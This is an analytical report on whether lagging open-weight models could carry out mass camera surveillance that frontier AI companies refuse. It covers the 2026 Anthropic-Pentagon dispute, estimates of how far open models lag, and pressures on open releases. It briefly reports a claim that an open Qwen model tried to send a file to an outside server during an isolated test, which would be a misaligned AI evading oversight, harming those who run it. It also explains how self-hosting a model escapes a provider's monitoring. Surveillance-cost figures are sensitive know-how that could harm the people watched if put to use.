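# Open-Weight AI Models and Camera Surveillance: Can Models Behind the Frontier Do the Work That Frontier Companies Refuse?

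## Where does the question come from, and what exactly is claimed?

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own machines. With most frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, the developer keeps the parameters on servers it controls and sells access. This lets the developer refuse customers, which is no longer possible once someone has a copy of the model. Frontier companies have refused customers over surveillance, among other uses. In early 2026, a dispute between the US government and one such company raised the question of whether these refusals make any difference when a downloadable model might do the same work.

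### The dispute of 2026

The company was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It had been a willing supplier to the government. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025.

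The best record of what happened is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contests. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

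On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He added that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. This label lets the department exclude a supplier from national security systems on the grounds that an adversary might sabotage those systems. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on the 4th.

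OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's announcement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it published part of the contract and claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract's opening clause allows use "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had turned down. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, written by anonymous authors with an interest in national security law, points out that American agencies may lawfully buy data about Americans from private companies and analyse it in bulk, except for certain phone location data, so a contract that permits whatever the law permits adds little protection. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a clause that names purchased data and excludes "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. This answers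 much of the objection, though "deliberate" leaves room for argument about data that an agency gathers for some other purpose.

Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" clause by 24 February, according to Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*. On 1 May the department announced agreements for its classified networks with eight firms, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. Reflection is of particular interest here because DW describes it as a startup that makes open-source AI.

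Each side has won once in court. Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation broke the statute Hegseth had relied on. But the department had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform work the department considered authorised. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

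Meanwhile the department has mostly replaced Claude. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, a claim that deserves slightly less weight because he negotiated against Anthropic.

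The negotiators argued over surveillance in general, and it was a commentator who raised cameras in particular. OpenAI reported that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, noted in a personal post on Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, that OpenAI's contract does not cover domestic agencies such as the FBI or the immigration service.

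### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on a podcast, published an essay on the dispute, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, on 11 March 2026. Patel sympathized with Anthropic and signed a brief supporting the company that was filed in court the next day, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

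Patel accepts that the department has the right not to buy, because a military cannot let a private company hold a "kill switch" on technology its operations depend on. In Hegseth's place, Patel would probably have declined the deal too. But Patel objects to the attempt to ruin a company for declining to sell on the government's terms.

Patel argues that some mass surveillance is already legal in the United States because the Fourth Amendment does not cover data that people have shared with a bank, a phone carrier or an email provider. It has been impractical because no agency has the staff to monitor every camera feed, cross-reference every transaction or read every message. AI removes that limit. Patel estimates that processing the feeds from all 100 million cameras in the country would cost about $30 billion a year, and expects the cost to fall tenfold each year. Once the work is cheap,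 the only remaining barrier is a political expectation that American governments do not do this. Patel calls Anthropic's stand "valuable and commendable" because it helps to set that norm.

Patel then turns to the limits of what he has praised. The government has a lot of leverage over AI companies through power-plant permits, antitrust enforcement and its contracts with their partners. Patel thinks that spreading the technology more widely would make things even easier for the government, although some people conclude that the problem is having only three leading companies to pressure. He says the best models of early 2027 may be able to support mass surveillance if someone removes their safeguards, and that open models will be able to do the same by late 2027, "and certainly by 2028". A government that all three companies had refused could then use an open model that trails the frontier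 but is "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed".

Near the end, Patel argues more broadly that within 12 months a great many organisations will be able to train models as good as the frontier of March 2026, and that one of them will be willing to help. Patel therefore concludes that "individual acts of corporate courage" cannot solve the problem, and looks to laws and norms against using AI this way.

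The $30 billion price is based on what "pretty good" open models already cost in March 2026, which was ten cents per million tokens. (A token is the unit of text or image that a model processes and that sellers charge for; Patel allows 1,000 per camera image.) Patel does not address the problem this creates with the dates. If those models could take usable notes, the government had no need to wait until 2027 or 2028, and if they could not, the price is for a job that nobody could yet buy.

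The most likely explanation is that the essay is about two different jobs. The first is camera note-taking, which means turning a video feed into a text record that someone can search later, say for a white van outside a given building on Tuesday night. The second is full surveillance, where a system links those notes to transactions and messages and works out who matters. The forecast for 2027 and 2028 makes more sense for the second job, while the remark about the camera feed describes the first. The distinction matters because a model could be more than good enough for one job and poor at the other.

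Patel's two routes around a refusal also differ. A government can download a model and run it, or it can find a company willing to sell. So far the department has mainly taken the second route, buying from frontier companies. Open models are the fallback if every leading company refuses, which has not happened.

### The four premises

Stripped of the surrounding politics, the argument runs as follows.

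1. *Capabilities reach open weights soon.* Whatever a closed frontier model can do, an open-weight model will match after a fairly short lag, meaning the time between the first closed model to reach a level and the first open one. Patel's dates imply something like six to twelve months.
2. *Note-taking needs only a lagging model.* The work has a sufficient level, a capability at which the notes are good enough for the user's purpose, and progress at the frontier beyond that level is beside the point.
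3. *The cost is bearable.* A government could pay to run such a model on very many cameras, if not this year then soon.
4. *Therefore refusals do not prevent the surveillance.* A government that the frontier companies turn away will run an open model and get what it wanted.

The answer depends mostly on the sufficient level of capability. If an open model of 2026 already takes adequate notes, the length of the lag hardly matters for this task, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and even a complete halt to new open releases would not remove the capability. If adequate notes instead require something only the best closed models can do, such as following one person through a crowd across several cameras, the lag determines how long a refusal delays the capability, and changing the estimate of the lag by a year changes the estimated delay by a year.

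"Good enough" also varies with the user. A police force searching last week's footage can tolerate many missed details, since an officer will look at whatever the search returns, but a system that sends officers out on its own alerts cannot tolerate many false alarms. The relevant models are vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. (Patel's term, "multimodal", is slightly wider.) Parity between open and closed models at writing code or proving theorems is therefore weak evidence about how they compare at analysing camera footage.

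The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. It also assumes that the model is the scarce ingredient, and that a government with an adequate open model would have access to the camera feeds, computers, engineers and legal cover it needs. That may well be true of the US government, but it is less obvious for a mid-sized city, where a ready-made product from a willing vendor could matter more than any model the city could download.

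Patel thinks that refusals will not stop the surveillance, but that Anthropic was right to refuse anyway. These claims are consistent as long as a refusal can do some good other than stopping the surveillance. People often go further and argue that there is no point in withholding help because someone else will supply it. Patel does not make this argument, known as the replaceability argument.

### What a company can refuse, and from where

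"Refusal" covers three different things, and a downloadable substitute does not affect them in the same way.

The company can train the model to decline certain requests. This behaviour is stored in the model's parameters, so it goes wherever they go. An open-weight model trained to refuse requests to track a named person will still refuse them on a police server, at least until someone with the skill to retrain it removes that behaviour. This kind of refusal worried the appeals court, because a Claude built not to do certain work would still refuse it on the department's own systems.

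The company can also set usage terms that customers must accept, and close the accounts of customers who break them or whom it no longer wishes to serve. Enforcing terms and closing accounts both depend on the company hosting the model, meaning that it runs the model on machines it controls and customers' requests pass through them. Some open-weight models do come with a licence that forbids certain uses, but a developer that cannot see the requests will rarely learn of a breach and cannot cut off the user if it does.

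The commercial version of Claude has live safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic supplied to the department, had only a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not access its scores. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once deployed. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could sue or decline to supply the next model, but it could not have detected a violation as it happened. In that respect, a closed model on a customer's classified network is much like an open-weight one.

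OpenAI's main argument for having the better deal was that its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether the department keeps to the red lines. Astral Codex Ten replied, fairly, that OpenAI had disclosed too little about those safeguards for outsiders to judge them. Barak argued in Windows on Theory that the safeguards need not be perfect, given the "mass" nature of mass surveillance. That seems right, within limits, because a filter that misses most individual requests should still catch some when millions arrive. But the filter only works on requests that reach OpenAI's machines, and a government running its own copy of an open model would send none.

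## How long do open-weight models take to match the frontier?

Patel's first premise, that open-weight models soon match whatever frontier models can do, is the easiest of the four to measure. Several groups have estimated the lag, and their figures for 2026 range from about two months to about eight, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the groups measure the lag.

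### How to compute a lag

An open model's lag is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and its own release. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines each model's results on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) into a single number. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so GLM-5.2's lag is 103 days, or 3.4 months.

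yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, repeated this sum for every open-weight model that had beaten all the open models before it, 23 out of 324. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, which in December 2024 only equalled Claude 3 Opus from the previous February. Recent leaders have come out two to three and a half months behind. The shortest lag is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which equalled Claude Sonnet 4.6. The early part of the curve is shaky, because the index uses today's hard benchmarks and models from 2023 all score near the bottom of them.

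The lag is the age of the closed model that the best open model equals, so a short lag doesn't mean that the best open model is nearly as good as the best closed one. When GLM-5.2 came out with a score of 51, Claude Fable 5 already had a score of 60. Past lags can help forecast when a government will be able to download a model as good as Claude Fable 5, but only if open developers keep catching up at the same pace.

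The 3.4-month lag applies to the day GLM-5.2 was released. A month later, if no better open model has appeared, the best open model matches a closed model that is 4.4 months old. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than the lag a user faces on an average day.

### Three months, four months or seven

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, averages the gap between open and closed models over days, using its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long it had been since the closed frontier was level with the best open model available that day. The average was four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average since January 2023 at 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). There was no gap for part of 2024, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model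 of the time.

Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but this doesn't necessarily mean the lag grew. The newer figure is well within the uncertainty around the older one, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, averaging first over levels of capability and later over days.

Both figures also use a generous standard for when an open model has matched a closed one. Index scores are estimates, so in the 2026 analysis Epoch randomly resampled the underlying benchmark results many times and recomputed the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

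A smaller difference is when each method starts counting the lag. The calculation for GLM-5.2 starts when a closed model first reached the score, while Epoch starts when the frontier moved past that score. If a closed model leads for three months before a better one replaces it, and an open model later equals the first one, the lag is three months shorter by Epoch's method.

The gap in index points gives a rough check on the result without any matching rule. Over the same five months, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 8 points on average. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch uses to illustrate a gap of this size, came out eight and a half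 months apart. So Epoch's data fit a lag of six or seven months at least as well as the four months in its headline.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that any single index misleads over several years, because a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, they split the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

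Among reasoning models, a new version of DeepSeek R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview eight and a half months after o1-preview's release in September 2024. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, the researchers found that Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

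Three eras are weak evidence for that claim, and the drop from eight and a half months to six is well short of a halving. It is more useful to think of the gap as moving in cycles. A frontier company finds a new way to make models better and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did. An average taken late in a cycle will make the gap look short, and it will not show when the next jump is coming.

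Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extends the trend in the same Intelligence Index gap until the gap closes, on the date in the title. The autumn's measurements gave little sign that this would happen on time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were still about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning in September, and six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

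### One model, two months behind or eight

Careful estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag range from about two months to about eight. Its lag on the Intelligence Index was 2.2 months, and DeepSeek's own technical report put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

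CAISI compares models tested on overlapping sets of tasks by fitting an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task to all the results at once. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

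The individual tests explain more than the total does. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
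| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model is about as good as Opus 4.6, or slightly better, on the mathematics and science tests, but it scores 16 or 17 points lower on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI has never published the PortBench tasks, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 set it used, whereas anyone can read the questions in GPQA, one of the science tests. Published questions end up in training data. Even when they don't, developers can train on similar tasks, which raises the score without improving the model as much at other work. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks a plausible reason is that their developers tune them more heavily to public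 ones.

Leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking challenges are public too and DeepSeek's model did badly on them. Part of the difference comes from which abilities each test suite covers. Mathematics competitions no longer separate the top models, since all three score above 90%, so a suite full of them makes every model look close to the frontier. CAISI gives hacking and abstract puzzles the same weight as mathematics, which makes its estimate longer.

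CAISI is an American agency assessing Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it took sensible precautions. It chose its benchmarks before seeing results. It also ran the model on servers it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which matters because a badly configured copy of an open model performs below the model's real level.

Estimates for GLM-5.2 also differ, but by less. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would make it two months behind at most. The Intelligence Index puts the lag at 3.4 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI's estimate of the lag therefore fell from eight months to six between two evaluations, but the later results don't include the abstract puzzles, one of DeepSeek's weak spots, so the change of tests may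 explain part of the improvement.

On hacking alone, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the model whose position is hardest to describe with a single lag. The newsletter Interconnects judged it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1. On the SemiAnalysis benchmarks it scored higher than Claude Fable 5, a closed model that had been out for little more than a month, which would mean no lag at all. Yet Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable for their own daily work. They credit Anthropic's better software around the model, and also think benchmarks are an imperfect measure of real work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary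 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

### Models that the companies hold back

All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, which can come months after its developer finishes it. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider the case where Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos, a model of the same class as Claude Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable came out. A four-month lag could easily become eight months if measured from the end of training.

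The right date to measure from depends on the question. A measure of how far ahead the frontier companies are should include their unreleased models. For a government that has just lost access to a commercial model, the release date is the better start, because the government could not have bought the model earlier. Models supplied only to selected customers fall in between. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview this way from April, and in CAISI's July results it solved 80% of PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2. A government among the selected customers loses more from a refusal than the lag behind publicly released models suggests.

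### Does the lag hold for images?

None of the estimates so far measures how well models interpret camera images. CAISI's tests cover code, hacking, science and mathematics, and CAISI describes two of its three mathematics sets as text-only. A model can outperform other open-weight models on these tests and still be mediocre at interpreting photographs, or unable to accept them as input.

The closest evidence comes from an Epoch AI test of how well models reason about what they see, which uses 60 photos Epoch AI took of three IKEA furniture builds. In an early trial, staff laid out and labelled the pieces of one item, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each piece first appears. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026, and that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

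Seven months is close to the stricter estimates for general capability, so open developers don't seem to be neglecting images. The lag could still make a big difference in practice, because the frontier gained about five percentage points a month on this test. If progress was steady, a model seven months behind would score about 36 points lower. But the test used only 60 photos, and matching a part to a diagram takes several steps of spatial reasoning, which makes it harder than writing most camera notes, such as "white van, parked, two people". On the other hand, the photos are still, and presumably better lit and closer up than the view from a pole above a car park, which makes the task easier. Seven months is therefore a rough figure for difficult visual reasoning. For simple description, the lag matters only if open models are still short of the sufficient level.

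### Models that fit on one graphics card

The top-ranked open-weight models are free to download but not easy to run. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it on data-centre processors. A national government can afford those, but a town or a shop would more likely want a model that fits on a single gaming graphics card.

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models that can run on a single gaming card lag behind the frontier. The best such card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500, and Epoch estimated that its memory could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. Epoch drew one trend line through the best models within the size limit of their time and another through the best models of any size. The average gap between the lines was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of exam questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where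 people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four measures without fixed questions, as we would expect if developers tune small models to the benchmarks. Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its figures. However, small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models. All four measures test only text.

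Small models have since improved considerably. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2, which is 28 times its size. (Artificial Analysis had raised GLM-5.2's score slightly since June.) If GLM-5.2 was still level with GPT-5.4, and a one-point difference means little, a model that can run on one graphics card was by then about five and a half months behind the closed frontier. This estimate is rough because it relies on one index, made up mostly of public tests.

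Whether such a model fits on the card depends on how it is used. Epoch assumes that the user compresses the parameters to about half a byte each, so 27 billion parameters take 13.6 gibibytes (GiB) of memory. The text and images the model is working on take another 6.6 GiB if they come to 8,000 tokens, and other software takes 2 GiB. The total is 22.2 GiB, and an RTX 5090 offers 29.8. But models often get their best scores by reasoning at length. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory grows to about 15 GiB and the total to 30.6, which is too much for the card unless the user finds further ways to save memory. Camera notes require fewer tokens. At Patel's 1,000 tokens an image, 8,000 tokens leave room for several images and a short description of each. A small model may therefore do this job on one card, though not with the long reasoning behind its best scores.

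### Patel's dates against the measurements

Patel's dates for full surveillance allow open developers roughly six to twelve months to catch up with the closed models of early 2027. If a closed model reaches the necessary level in February 2027, an open equivalent would follow in April with a two-month lag, or in October with an eight-month lag. A version that could run on a single graphics card, with a lag of six to twelve months, would arrive between August 2027 and February 2028. On this evidence, Patel's forecast is cautious about the lag, but none of these studies can confirm its assumption that a closed model will be good enough in early 2027.

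The longer estimates are probably the better guide for surveillance. Developers have not seen an agency's camera footage and cannot tune their models to it, so it is much more like a private test than a public one. Six to eight months is therefore a more reasonable working figure than two to four, though the only image test among these measurements is small. Whether that figure holds will depend on who keeps releasing capable models and why.

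Patel predicted that a great many organisations would match the frontier of March 2026 within a year. On the Intelligence Index, one organisation did so in three months, when GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.4, which had come out six days before Patel's essay. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 three months further behind. Neither result shows that a great many organisations can match the frontier, because the lag is measured only to the first open model that catches up. One such model is enough for this argument, since everyone else can copy it.

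Camera note-taking may not need models from 2027. At a lag of eight months, the best open models of December 2026 match the closed frontier of April 2026, a month after Patel wrote. Even at twelve months, the longest lag given for models that run on a single graphics card, a small open model now matches the closed frontier of December 2025. If closed models could take adequate notes by then, small open models can do so now.

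## What keeps capable open-weight models coming, and could the supply stop?

Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier because their developers have several ways to copy the leading companies' work or repeat it at lower cost. As of late 2026, American policy and the developers' finances are making some of these methods harder to use.

### How capability spreads

The most open way to keep capable models coming is to publish the work behind them. In January 2026, *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) released the weights, training data and code for a family of vision-language models that handle video, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training or improve on it. The researchers, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, built two of the three versions on Alibaba's open Qwen3 language models. Chinese developers also build on one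 another's work, and in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks American companies have no answer to this deliberate sharing.

The second route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, or images to describe, and trains its own model to give similar answers. Ordinary paid access to the stronger model is enough. LLaVA-Video, an open model from 2024, learned to describe video partly from captions written by one of OpenAI's GPT models. According to Clark and colleagues, developers of the strongest open-weight video models either rely on closed models in this way or don't disclose how they trained their models.

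Training a model to describe video doesn't seem to require a closed model as a teacher, though. For Molmo2, people described 104,000 videos aloud, and software turned the recordings into captions averaging 924 words, compared with 547 for LLaVA-Video's. Molmo2 beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a comparison by human raters, although its largest version has only 8 billion parameters. The project did use a closed model for another of its datasets. Claude drafted answers from text captions, without access to the videos, and annotators corrected them.

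Training also keeps getting cheaper. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the new design got 2.5 times as much capability from the same amount of computing. The Decoder (2026) reported that Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its software at the same time, which could help competitors make the same saving.

Finally, small models catch up with large ones. By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had nearly caught up with the much larger GLM-5.2. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Model size matters a lot for cameras because the user pays to process every image.

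### Pressure on the supply

Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba had released the weights of a Max model only once before, in August, so this is less of a retreat than it looks. A Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), adds that Alibaba still plans to release the smaller Qwen4 models openly. The smaller models are the most likely to end up processing camera feeds.

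The US government's new chip rule could do more damage. American export controls stop Chinese companies from importing the best NVIDIA chips, so many have rented them in data centres abroad. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences and is meant to restrict this. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, and that its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

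Longer gaps between releases leave users further behind the frontier on average, even if each new model arrives as close to it as the last one did. The average age of a developer's newest model is three months with releases every six months, and six months with yearly releases. Moving from six-monthly to yearly releases would put Moonshot's users three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each release. Other developers' models would make up some of the difference, unless the rule slows them too.

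American companies have also become better at detecting and blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one person told The Business Times that these safeguards had partly delayed it. The chip rule could delay it further, to early 2027 or later. Lambert had expected distillation to matter less over time, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) went further and predicted that changes in distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. The account of GLM-5.5's delay is some evidence against that prediction, but it comes from one unnamed person and concerns a model of about 3 trillion parameters. Molmo2 is better evidence for models that describe video, and it supports the prediction.

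Money may limit the supply more than anything else. A developer that gives its weights away has paid for the training, and competitors can then sell access to the model. When Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison noted that seven providers were already offering the model through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot had anticipated this, and its licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million in a year. The blog Interconnected pointed out that the US government could use sanctions to forbid American companies from signing such agreements. None of this affects an agency that downloads a copy and runs it for its own use.

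Interconnects predicts that Chinese developers will run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect will show in their models three to nine months later. If so, the supply of the best open models could shrink during 2027.

### Who would still release models?

Some developers don't need to make money from their open models. NVIDIA, which releases the Nemotron models, sells the chips that open models run on. Google can fund its open Gemma models from its other businesses, and the Allen Institute is a research institute. Interconnects cites Gemma 4 and Nemotron as reasons to think that American open models will start to regain ground in early 2027. In July, 25 companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter asking Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Chinese developers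 haven't given up on open releases either. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to publish its weights by 4 November.

American models also matter here because an American agency may not trust a Chinese model. Stan mentions a claim by the AI company Cohere that an open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A model couldn't send files out of a network with no outside connection, but a security office might still reject it. If it did, the agency would be left with models such as Gemma, Nemotron and Molmo2, and the chip rule is not aimed at their developers.

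Other countries could ignore a ban on releasing models above a certain size. Interconnects argues that training a model slightly behind the frontier costs little compared with running one for many customers, so some other government would eventually pay to train one and publish it. This is plausible for models that write notes on camera footage, which can be small, but less convincing for models that match the frontier if the cost of reaching it keeps rising.

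### What a halt would leave in place

If the pressure worked and nobody released another open-weight model after December 2026, open models would stop improving while closed ones continued, so the lag would grow by a month every month. Refusals would then matter much more for tasks beyond the capability of today's open models. Patel expected open models to support full surveillance by late 2027 or 2028. A halt before then could leave full surveillance to companies that are able to refuse it, but a halt in 2029 would probably come too late.

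If new releases stopped, almost nothing would change for a task that open models already do well enough. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive, while a model like Qwen 3.8 27B can fit on a memory stick. If every website that hosts these models removed them, existing copies would work as well as before. Users would miss out on improvements, and an old model would lack information about new cars or police uniforms, but its owner could describe these in the prompt or train the model further. New processors would also keep making the old model cheaper to run.

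Lambert observes that people often set up an open model once it performs well enough and then never replace it. A police department satisfied with its model's notes would have little reason to care about the following year's releases.

### Could developers leave the ability out?

If a released model can't be recalled, a developer might try to keep it from learning the dangerous skill at all. Moonshot tried this with hacking. It had noticed that its models got better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up their later training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company then removed the security material from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the security material included.

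The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%, so filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, which means the filter removed only about a sixth of the gain. Much of the skill seems to come from learning to code well. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid advancing the limit of what any model can do, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

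Image description would be much harder to remove than computer-security material, which a developer can identify and take out while keeping ordinary programming. Descriptions of surveillance footage can't be separated in the same way, because a caption such as "a man in a red jacket gets out of a white van" could help a blind person, a film archive or a self-driving car as easily as a police force. Clark and colleagues list security and traffic monitoring as uses of video understanding alongside robotics, video search and sports analysis. A model that couldn't write such a caption would be useless for most of these.

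Leaving out vision could also make a model worse at text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved the model's scores on two text-based exams. Moonshot trained the model on images and text together, so it could not simply leave out vision.

A developer could more realistically leave out narrower skills, for instance by removing photographs that link faces to names. The model might then be worse at identifying people, but it would still describe their clothes, vehicles and movements. An agency could also pair it with face recognition software.

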